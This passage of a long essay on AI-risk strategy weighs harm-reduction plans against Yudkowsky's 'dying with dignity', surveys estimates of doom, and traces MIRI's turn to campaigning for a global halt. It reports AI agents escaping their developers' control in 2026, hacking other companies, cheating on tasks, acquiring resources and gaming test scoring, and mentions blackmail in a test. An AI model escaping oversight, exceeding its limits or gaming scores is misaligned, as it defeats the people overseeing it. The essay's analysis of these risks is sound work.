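Lifland accepted that the simplicity was a real advantage, and that Plan A carried a greater risk of disaster from accidentally moving too fast. He said that if the deal were very unlikely to collapse, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better. The disagreement therefore depends on how long governments can keep an agreement and how much imperfectly trusted AIs can contribute to alignment. There is little direct evidence about either.

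### How this differs from dying with dignity

Yudkowsky and the people who write harm-reduction plans make different assumptions. In 2022 he treated the failure of both alignment and international cooperation as close to settled. Hobbhahn assumed only that cooperation would fail. Greenblatt wrote a plan for each of several levels of political will. *AI 2040* departs furthest from Yudkowsky's assumptions because it supposes that American leaders will choose wisely, although it requires every other government to behave realistically. Its Plan A is only partly a harm-reduction plan, because it tries to improve poor conditions before anybody builds superintelligence under them.

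They also wrote for different people. Yudkowsky addressed individuals who already shared his forecast. Hobbhahn, Clymer and Greenblatt wrote mainly for people who work at AI companies or can influence them, and the AI Futures Project wrote for American policymakers. This accounts for some of the difference in tone. Advice about how to feel is of little use to a company's safety team, which can act on a list of precautions whatever its members think of the odds.

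The two approaches differ most in the compromises they accept. Harm reduction can mean helping a company stay competitive, supporting standards that the company can evade, and relying on AIs that may not be trustworthy. Karnofsky went further, allowing that some actions might be right even if they made the community of people worried about AI worse at reasoning together, or risked making the situation worse. Yudkowsky was counting on clear and honest thinking, so he had much more reason to protect it. But he didn't object to all work close to the companies. He valued Olah's research partly for the warning it might give one of them.

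Harm reducers usually define success as avoiding a takeover, and they judge a plan by how likely it is to do that. Yudkowsky's dignity points are only a short-term guide to the same goal, so the two sides agree in principle on what they want. In practice, an engineer who follows Greenblatt will ask which handover would be least dangerous, while a strict reader of Yudkowsky's post may decide that the handover is hopeless and look for work that would matter if something unexpected happened.

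Finally, they disagree about **when to stop building**. Under Greenblatt's Plan C, the company stops for as long as its lead allows, then goes ahead with whatever safety it has achieved. *AI 2040* would have governments pause until they were confident, but it sets the pace partly out of concern about going too slowly. Yudkowsky's 2022 post contains no equivalent, but MIRI's later *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt all work that advances general AI until development can proceed safely. People could keep using existing systems. MIRI thinks it could take decades before safe development is possible, far longer than Lifland would expect such an agreement to last.

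## Is failure near certain, and have there been positive surprises?

MIRI would wait decades for safe superintelligence because its leaders think that building it any sooner would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, most of the plans in *AI 2040* would do little except change when that happens. If humanity's chances are closer to 50%, those plans are some of the most valuable work anyone could do, because one extra bit, which doubles the odds of survival, would then raise the probability of survival by about 17 percentage points.

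The estimate also affects how specific a person's preparations should be. Near the middle of the success curve, people can choose the best available plan and concentrate on it. Near the bottom, every known plan probably fails, and most of the remaining hope lies in something nobody has thought of. Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 1 percent chance of survival, and thinks there is a 1.5 percent chance of a surprise that would raise it to 50 percent. Three quarters of humanity's chance then comes from the futures with the surprise. Skills that add one bit after the surprise, and are useless without it, raise the overall chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. A plan that adds one bit in all the other futures raises it by no more than that. Since nobody knows what the surprise would be, the skills have to be general.

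### The argument for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is conditional on some group building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", in the passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. Someone could accept the claim and still expect humanity to survive, if they expected governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

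Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent will give a mature AI preferences that are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, though nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would come to love ice cream. The AI could kill people without hating them, because many large projects, such as those that give off enormous amounts of waste heat, would do so as a side effect. Engineers would have to get alignment right the first time, because they can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone.

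A reviewer who had argued with Yudkowsky for years accepted about half of this. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that people couldn't contain a superintelligence with long-term goals of its own, and compares their plans to five-year-olds plotting against a parent. But the reviewer thought the book barely defended the assumption that such goals are unavoidable. Perhaps somebody could build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions and has no other goals. The reviewer also found little support for the claim that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, which is the main reason not to wait for clearer warnings. Someone can think both assumptions are quite likely and still be far from certain of catastrophe.

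### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) went further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, arguing that the comparison with evolution is wrong. They founded Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They argued that evolution can only adjust a genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They thought this made gradient descent more like upbringing. A child raised among people who all think it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably come to think so too.

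They also denied that there would be a sharp line between AI too weak to do harm and AI too strong to stop. Microsoft can in some ways resist attempts to control it but can't conquer the world, and they expected AIs to spend a long time in a similar position. During that time developers could find and fix problems, as OpenAI had done between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without solving alignment in general.

Their main complaint was a lack of evidence, since millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that friendly words from a system trained to produce them tell us little about its aims. Barnett and colleagues answered that the same suspicion could apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plan to poison everybody, but they argued that nobody should believe this without some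 specific sign of it.

The comparison leaves out that people know a great deal about why humans share food, and that very few colleagues have poisoned anyone. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. One commenter on the essay added that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until an AI is capable enough to carry it out, in which case a pessimist would expect weaker systems not to show it.

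That defence also limits what the pessimists can count as evidence for their theory. If good behaviour from today's AIs is no evidence against the theory because both sides expected it, then bad behaviour supports the theory only if the pessimists expected it more than their opponents did. In that case, its absence would have counted against them, at least slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in support of their view, including blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks, so they can't also treat years of good behaviour as irrelevant. Barnett and colleagues thought the list supported the opposite theory, because blackmail and cheating are very human things to do. This is less comforting than they made it sound, since a human with vastly more power than everyone else would be dangerous too.

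So the charge is fair against how Yudkowsky and Soares handle some of their evidence, but the theory is testable. It would lose support if AI agents often had a chance to escape their developers' control and didn't take it. In the summer of 2026, some agents had such a chance and took it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, were active online in June, and were hacking other companies by July. They worked in swarms, appointed leaders, cheated on tasks and acquired resources.

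This is a bad result for anyone who was reassured by how rarely AIs misbehave, but it doesn't show that the agents had alien aims. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. That resembles reward hacking, in which an AI earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks, so both those who had warned of possible extinction and those who hadn't can claim to have predicted this kind of behaviour.

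### What people estimate now

Published estimates range from zero to almost 100 percent, but they are often for different outcomes. At the high end, a *New York Times* reporter recalls in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that Yudkowsky told him when they first met that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him. In a July 2026 interview quoted in Twyman's *The Rest of the Story*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 70 percent chance that things go "horribly wrong like human extinction", which could include disasters that some people survive.

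Paul Christiano thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI development ends disastrously if developers press on as fast as they can, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of a November 2026 interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk over the next year alone closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, partly because he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. At a meeting in February 2026, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They had chosen to attend and to let others publish their answers, so they may not represent the field.

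At the other end, the economist Noah Smith has put the chance of doom at 0.1 percent. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the chance of doom by 2050 was "literally zero". He thinks competition and the cost of data centres will stop any one AI from taking over. But he also saw a 5 percent chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one. Many people would call that doom, so part of his disagreement with them is about what counts as surviving.

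There is little sign that the pessimists have grown more hopeful, and some people have become more worried. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024) that her estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes had been 20 to 40 percent in 2023 and now felt more like 60. She attributed some of the rise to events but most of it to a year of feeling frightened and powerless every day. Such feelings probably also affect the estimates of others who think about the subject all day. Christiano's view changed mainly on timing. He said a hypothetical future risk had become a severe one within six to twelve months.

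The clearest change at MIRI was in its leaders' view of the public. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected more comforting voices to win the public over. By the time of the book, according to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thought people were tired of cautious messages and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly.

### How much good news a pessimist can expect

A person who is nearly certain of failure can't also think that a large positive surprise is likely. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise they already have a reason to change it. If p is their present estimate of survival and q is the chance that evidence will raise it to s or more, then

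q ≤ p / s

With p at 1 percent and s at 50 percent, q is at most 2 percent. For someone at 0.5 percent, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's remark to the reporter implies, q is at most 1 percent. It reaches these limits only if every other outcome leaves no hope at all. The limit applies to the whole future, not to each new piece of evidence, so expecting several moderate surprises in a row doesn't raise it. For someone at 1 percent, the chance that their estimate will ever double three times, to 8 percent, is at most one in eight.

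Small good surprises can be common even when survival is very unlikely. A pessimist who puts the odds of survival at 1 percent might see a 90 percent chance of moving up to 1.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling to 0.1 percent. Those outcomes average to 1 percent, so the starting estimate is consistent with expecting mostly good news. A run of encouraging news therefore doesn't refute the pessimist, provided each piece raises the estimate only slightly. Yudkowsky can also consistently expect more bad surprises than good ones, because an estimate of 1 percent can fall by at most one percentage point but rise by up to 99, so a rare large rise can offset frequent small falls.

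For Yudkowsky and Soares the surprise could be political, because their claim is about what happens if superintelligence is built. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives humanity a 0.5 percent chance if companies build superintelligence soon and a 60 percent chance under a lasting halt. Their overall estimate is 1 percent only if they think a halt is less than 1 percent likely. If events persuaded them that a halt was 10 percent likely, their estimate would rise to about 6.5 percent, a gain of nearly three bits, without any progress on alignment. By the formula above, they should have given such a change at most a 16 percent chance beforehand, so it would be a pleasant surprise but wouldn't prove their original view unreasonable.

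### Did anyone listen?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2022 that, in the end, nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger, but by late 2026 many people were listening. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. In September, Ezra Klein called in his *New York Times* column for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, described a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their worries to themselves spoke up once they saw others doing so.

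Voters had also moved towards regulating AI, or had favoured it all along. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash. Leading the Future, a political fund, had started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it reported no new donations in the quarter before the election, while groups that favour safety rules had become a major source of money.

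It is much less clear that governments will act on this. Wiblin describes President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing AI development and to any binding regulation. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. His administration did set up a Super Intelligence Force, which at its first meeting in October commissioned a report on the risks and asked for a way to report incidents. Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. Neither government has agreed to slow AI development.

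Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government on AI risk, expected Trump and Xi to order a pause only after an AI had killed many people, perhaps by cutting off power to 93 million people for a month. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty was unrealistic because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that nobody could yet verify Chinese compliance with confidence. Yudkowsky had warned against hoping that a disaster would prompt action, because he didn't think fright made people careful. The disaster would also have to frighten both governments while leaving them in charge.

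The prediction that nobody would listen was therefore wrong, though the attention may still not produce results. Someone who thought in 2022 that a halt was impossible because almost nobody would ever want one should now be more hopeful, but someone who thought governments would keep competing whatever the public wanted has less reason to change their mind.

### Did anyone stop?

Yudkowsky also predicted that managers who heard a warning would find good reasons to carry on. Events in 2026 went better than he predicted. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported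 that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. Both companies did this with competitors close behind them, which was one of the excuses Yudkowsky had imagined.

But the pauses were short. By 19 November, less than two months after the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. OpenAI had promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't by itself show whether OpenAI had found good safeguards or the warning sign had disappeared in the way Yudkowsky described.

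Yudkowsky had written that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. Other companies didn't wait while OpenAI dealt with the consequences of its agents' behaviour. In October, Facebook's parent company Meta released Muse Wonder, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. In *AI #190* Mowshowitz called the safety culture at the leading companies broken. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers without, in his view, explaining why. Christiano thinks a longer pause would also risk theft, because the companies' security is too weak to protect a powerful system while they delay. Wiblin thought it entirely possible that the Chinese government was already stealing their models.

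On the other hand, *Have we already lost?* (2026) points out that most of the government safety institutes and company safety teams of 2024, whose staff might notice a danger, still existed in the spring of 2026, and that many had grown.

The break-ins were partly good news. The agents did real damage but were nowhere near able to kill everyone, so developers got a warning while they could still act on it. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert interviewed by Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, expects many more such failures and thinks each will give people a chance to learn and, if necessary, to stop. This is the gradual process that Barnett and his co-authors had predicted, but it was slow. Yudkowsky and colleagues say the agents started breaking loose in May, OpenAI partly admitted it at the end of July, and the public learned how serious it was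 only in August. Three months may be an acceptable delay when the agents are trying to get a test's scoring rules, but it wouldn't be if Christiano is right that superintelligence could be a year away.

None of this makes alignment look easier. The most useful surprise for alignment would be AI that does good alignment research, which Karnofsky and the plans for a handover depend on. The early evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues reported that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the original researchers rejected both results. In October, OpenAI published solutions to what Mowshowitz counted as 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. That progress may not carry over to the part of alignment that worries MIRI most, because people can check a proof even if they distrust the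 AI that wrote it, but don't yet have a comparable way to check a claim that a more powerful system will stay friendly.

### Whether the exact figure matters

Elmore thought people spent too much time on these numbers. She considered a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe more than enough reason to seek a pause, and thought that above that level, differences in people's estimates generally didn't affect what they should do. With about eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. She suspected that some people talk themselves into estimates above 90 percent because, as libertarians, they would consider it wrong to interfere at any lower risk. A reader who had spent years around AI safety replied that this was unfamiliar to them, and that people in the field commonly say a risk of 1, 5 or 10 percent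 is enough to justify taking AI very seriously.

Events have given her main point some support. In November 2026 Ege Erdil, one of the three who had called the stories of doom unfalsifiable, met Kokotajlo for what their host expected to be a debate. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that civilisation needed a plan that made sense either way. They still disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs are mostly pleasant.

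Elmore's threshold works best for deciding whether to campaign for a pause, which is the question she cares about. It is less useful for deciding what to do if the campaign fails. A machine learning engineer who puts the risk at 25 percent has good reason to join an AI company and make its next system a little safer. One who puts it at 99.5 percent may think the same job only speeds up AI development, and that general preparation or more campaigning would be a better use of the time. The risk estimate also affects how long a pause should last, because waiting has downsides too.

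The first decision doesn't require near certainty, though. Christiano rejected most of Yudkowsky's forecast in 2022 and still thinks there is an even chance of avoiding disaster if AI development continues at full speed. In November 2026 he called for a pause in improving the methods behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment were ready for it.

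## What the pessimists did from 2022 to 2026

In March 2023, less than a year after a 2022 post in which he advised people not to pin their hopes on survival, Yudkowsky called for a much longer halt to AI development than the six-month pause proposed in an open letter that month. MIRI then prioritized campaigning for a worldwide halt over its own research. People who had resigned themselves to extinction would have little reason to campaign, so either Yudkowsky didn't mean the 2022 post as resignation or he and his colleagues changed their minds.

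### The call for a shutdown

After an open letter asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months, Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that six months was far too short. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted governments to ban large new training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for their own armed forces.

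Governments would also shut down the largest clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He considered an exception for AIs trained only on problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters at all.

Yudkowsky's ideas about enforcement caused the most argument. He wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought this made sense for someone as certain of doom as Yudkowsky but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20 percent. Another thought a risk of 10 or 20 percent could justify a response roughly this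 drastic, and that critics needed to do the arithmetic.

A comparison of expected deaths supports Yudkowsky more than his critic assumed. To use invented numbers, if enforcement cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 10 percent to 5, it would save about 400 million lives in expectation. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would cancel that gain only if enforcement made such a war 20 percentage points more likely. An increase that large is quite possible if the United States bombs a data centre in China, but much less so if the target is in a country without nuclear weapons. A defender of the article thought bombing might never happen, because governments would try diplomacy and then sanctions first.

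Yudkowsky had a new reason for hope when he wrote the *Time* article. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause human extinction, they often said that maybe nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week and came up at a White House press briefing.

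Yudkowsky had asked governments to enforce a public agreement, which does not justify a bombing by a private person. At least one of his defenders worried about what else readers might conclude from his proposal, and wrote that even if the world needed enforceable treaties, this didn't make it "open season" on terrible ideas that sounded just as extreme. The defender referred readers to the 2022 post.

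The post's case against desperate acts had grown stronger in one respect since 2022, because pessimists now had much more public goodwill to lose. They hoped to persuade officials and voters, and violence by a single believer could ruin their chances.

### Policy ahead of research

In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI had changed its priorities during 2023. Its first priority was now to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it would speak to a broad audience in support of that aim. It would continue some research, but probably as a lower priority.

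He gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had even less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. It also had more hope of being heard. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom, while senators and their staff took notes.

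One contributor dissented in a footnote. They thought MIRI was best at research, and expected persuading decision makers at AI companies to achieve more than hoping for much regulation within one to three years. That expectation has held up fairly well, since by late 2026 the companies had done more to slow down than governments had. A reader of the update feared that MIRI would fail at politics and also discourage people from doing technical research.

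The update also gave a reason for a very long halt. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't think people of present-day intelligence should attempt alignment at all. They wanted humanity to first make some people smarter, perhaps by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to those people. In 2022 Yudkowsky had favoured starting on this even though he thought there was no time for it, and a halt would provide that time.

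One reader thought uploading was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off. Another feared that even the kindest person, once uploaded and made superintelligent, might accidentally destroy everyone else over millions of subjective years. One reply was that much greater intelligence should also make the uploaded person better at avoiding mistakes. Either way, a halt would have to last a long time before this plan could start to work.

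### Refusing to open with a compromise

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, to stay close to what politicians already found acceptable and to save up credibility. The manager believed they meant well but turned the advice down for three reasons:

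- Many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach. Some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so there was a gap for somebody candid.
- Audiences were tired of ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them.
- The request was so large that officials would grant it only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their own children's.

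MIRI also feared that the usual bargaining would weaken any law until it no longer worked. In most areas of policy, half a measure brings roughly half the benefit. But if any company that builds superintelligence kills everyone, a law that stops nine companies out of ten does very little good. People who think better safeguards or a slower race would also help should be much more willing to bargain. One reader, who put the chance of doom below 20 percent, objected that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments.

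MIRI also made a smaller request, which was for governments and companies to build an "off-switch": the controls over computing and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development quickly if they ever decided to. An official can support this without believing that the danger is near. It also prepares governments for a scare, since one that decides to stop but can't find the chips will lose months.

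MIRI admitted in its strategy that bluntness could lose it invitations in the short term, and that a team new to politics was probably making mistakes. It wanted to keep talking to very technical audiences partly because they would hold it to a high standard. This fits the demand for honesty in the 2022 post.

### From a slogan to a draft treaty

In May 2025, MIRI's governance team began to fill in the details with *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which sets out research questions about how governments might respond to advanced AI. (Peter Barnett of MIRI is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) It covers misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule as well as loss of control over AI. Of its four broad scenarios, MIRI favoured the one in which countries build an off-switch together and later use it for an internationally coordinated halt.

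In November MIRI published its draft agreement for such a halt. In a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of its drafters had proposed an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research (Scher, 2025). The research limits matter because a cap on computing power will fail if somebody discovers how to build the same AI with far less of it.

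Chips are easier to verify than research, because training a frontier system takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced ones. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview in the Brazilian magazine Exame, Soares argued that the United States and China should treat these chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. Scher acknowledged that inspectors of research would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Strict inspectors would stop a good deal of useful science, while lenient ones might miss the discovery that makes the cap useless.

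MIRI also concedes that even a successful halt has a downside. In its communications strategy, MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic and waste a great deal of potential. A halt lasting decades would delay any help such AI could give to people who are ill or poor now, and many of them would die before it ended.

People sympathetic to a pause disagreed about how this one would end. A supporter of a controlled slowdown complained that the treaty has no good exit plan, because it would hold back practical safety research along with everything else. A defender of the treaty answered that its governing body could relax the rules once researchers had produced credible arguments for safety, and that it would be false precision to say more now. The supporter replied that the world would then be back in something like Plan A, with regulators approving one advance after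 another. MIRI's leaders could avoid this by waiting for smarter people to be created, but the halt would have to last until then.

### The book and the public campaign

The 2024 communications strategy included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to go with it. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025, and within days Yudkowsky and Soares were on CNN, ABC News Live and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon's *War Room*. By June 2026 the book was on sale in seven other languages.

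In that month MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the service also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that people who come for those subjects will be more willing to hear about extinction. MIRI had also published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington political newspaper, urging the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who hosted a public debate that included Soares, ended it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

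In 2024, MIRI said it would not invest in grass-roots advocacy or protests, though some of its staff went to protests on their own account. That had changed by June 2026, when its newsletter advertised a march in San Francisco and asked readers to press their political representatives for a halt. MIRI kept to its decision to rely less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already limited. The newsletter's list of public appearances included only Soares and Bourgon as speakers.

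MIRI also became more hopeful that other countries might cooperate. In its memo on China, updated in October 2026, MIRI argues that the Chinese government has shown willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. That autumn MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing the AI executives and more than a thousand employees who had called for a possible slowdown.

### How this fits with the 2022 post

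The pessimists' political work fits poorly with Yudkowsky's earlier statements that the problem was technical, and that Facebook would destroy the world even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back. A reader could easily have concluded from them that political work was a waste of time.

The claim about Facebook is a good argument for a worldwide halt, because if one company outside an agreement is enough to kill everyone, the agreement has to bind every company. For this reason, the *Time* article allowed no exceptions, and Soares wants the United States and China to control the chips. He told Exame that an agreement between those two countries alone would stop any company or other country from going ahead.

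Yudkowsky's estimate of what governments might do is harder to reconcile with the earlier statements. MIRI's *The Problem* describes extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. In 2022, his forecast had included their failure to do so. Bourgon acknowledged that MIRI had been wrong about this, since the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected.

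The events of 2023 were a positive surprise of the kind Yudkowsky had told people to prepare for, so they offer some test of his advice. Bensinger had expected a crucial surprise to come most likely from alignment research, but this one came from politics, where MIRI had little experience. In 2024 MIRI said a shortage of staff was the main limit on its communications, and suitable people were hard to find. Its reputation for candour was useful, but it had no large team of writers or policy experts ready. General preparation helps less than Yudkowsky suggested if people do nearly all of it in the field they already know.

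### Whether MIRI is still counting dignity points

The campaign can be understood as applying the log-odds rule to a newly available route to survival. The invented pessimist gives humanity a 1 percent chance of survival overall, based on 0.5 percent without a halt and 60 percent in the unlikely event of one. Doubling the chance of surviving without a halt, through alignment research, would raise the overall figure to 1.5 percent, while a campaign that made a halt just one percentage point more likely would raise it to 1.6 percent.

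Bourgon's explanation in the 2024 update supports this interpretation. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," he wrote, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. He repeated Yudkowsky's warnings against giving up and against piling up optimistic assumptions. He also thought that early policy work might help after a major AI disaster that people survived, even if nobody acted on it at first. He wanted MIRI to drop any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong, even one closely associated with the organisation.

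Other evidence suggests that MIRI has abandoned dying with dignity for a plan to win. It has a single definite aim, and it states on its home page that survival depends on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary. In 2026 it gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Soares has little interest in counting small gains in the odds. He compared humanity to passengers on a bus heading for a cliff. He told Exame that a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but that sensible people stop the bus before they debate the exact probability. He also pointed out that the book's title begins with "if".

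MIRI followed the 2022 rule when it decided to campaign, since it chose the route it thought most likely to improve very bad odds. Focusing on a single aim also fits the log-odds measure if MIRI is right that half measures achieve almost nothing. But MIRI has dropped Yudkowsky's advice about motivation. He had told individuals to care about their contribution because they couldn't expect to survive. Few voters will write to a senator just to double tiny odds of survival, so this advice would not work as a slogan for a political movement.

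A respected pessimist who says publicly that coordination is hopeless makes it a little less likely, a political difficulty that the 2022 post largely passed over. Governments are less likely to negotiate a treaty if everybody has heard that it can't happen, whereas expectations don't affect whether an alignment method works. The introduction to Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview with Bourgon, raises the question of whether resignation is itself part of the danger. Yudkowsky's rule that only the truth should decide what people believe still holds, but whether a halt is possible depends partly on how many people try for one.

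### When a pessimist supports a plan that will probably fail

In July 2026, Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen anyone spell out, in comments quoted by thezvi. He still doubted that Plan A would work, because he expected people who worked with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thought the honest answer was likely to be that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who heard it would probably push on anyway.

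But he thought Plan S, the complete shutdown, had a chance, and that attempting Plan A might produce the evidence for a shutdown. If humanity was especially competent and lucky, it might heed the warning signs in time. He therefore concluded that attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal".

This is faint praise, but it suggests that if a plan will probably fail, the failure should become visible while people are still alive to respond, and somebody should be able to stop AI development at that point. Plan A does fairly well by this standard because it holds AI at roughly human level for years and gives governments control of nearly all the chips. A race between companies does badly because the first clear sign of failure may come from a system that nobody can shut down.

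Yudkowsky's imaginary researcher at DeepMind also produced a warning, and the managers carried on because a rival was close behind. Under Plan A they would lose that excuse, since inspectors would be watching the rival too. But they could still carry on because the evidence might be ambiguous and the benefits of continuing would be enormous. Soares's hope therefore depends on governments deciding to stop after years of investing in AI development. That decision would be easier if they had agreed at the start which findings would trigger a shutdown.

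## Does the alternative escape the normalization objection?

Soares, a respected pessimist, said publicly that attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal", though he doubted the plan would work. The normalization objection applies to this kind of encouragement. If such comments make the danger seem acceptable and weaken the pressure to stop, then pessimists who make them are open to the objection, as are people who write harm-reduction plans. Dying with dignity avoids the objection in some respects, but in others it is more vulnerable to it than the plans are.

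### The argument in full

Hobbhahn's 2025 plan is a good example of what the objection is about. He imagined an AI company telling him that it would follow his plan but wouldn't accept more than three months of delay, and he wanted to have the best possible answer ready. He compared the result to making sure that a car at least has brakes. A pessimist would answer that nobody should accept the three-month limit in the first place. Set out step by step, the argument against publishing such a plan is:

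1. When respected people publish a plan that leaves a large risk of catastrophe, developers, officials and voters come to see that risk as more acceptable.
2. People who find the risk more acceptable put less pressure on governments, so a halt becomes less likely.
3. Humanity loses more from the lower chance of a halt than it gains from the plan's safeguards.
4. Publishing the plan therefore makes humanity less likely to survive.

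Someone could reasonably doubt any of the premises. A voter who has never thought about AI might be horrified rather than reassured to learn that Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 75 percent if almost nobody is willing to act. Officials may pay little attention to what researchers write. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment of a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, lgonza counts at least 530 documented meetings between the AI industry and British ministers from late 2024 to late 2025. If ministers find the risk acceptable, those meetings are a more likely cause than a post on a specialist forum.

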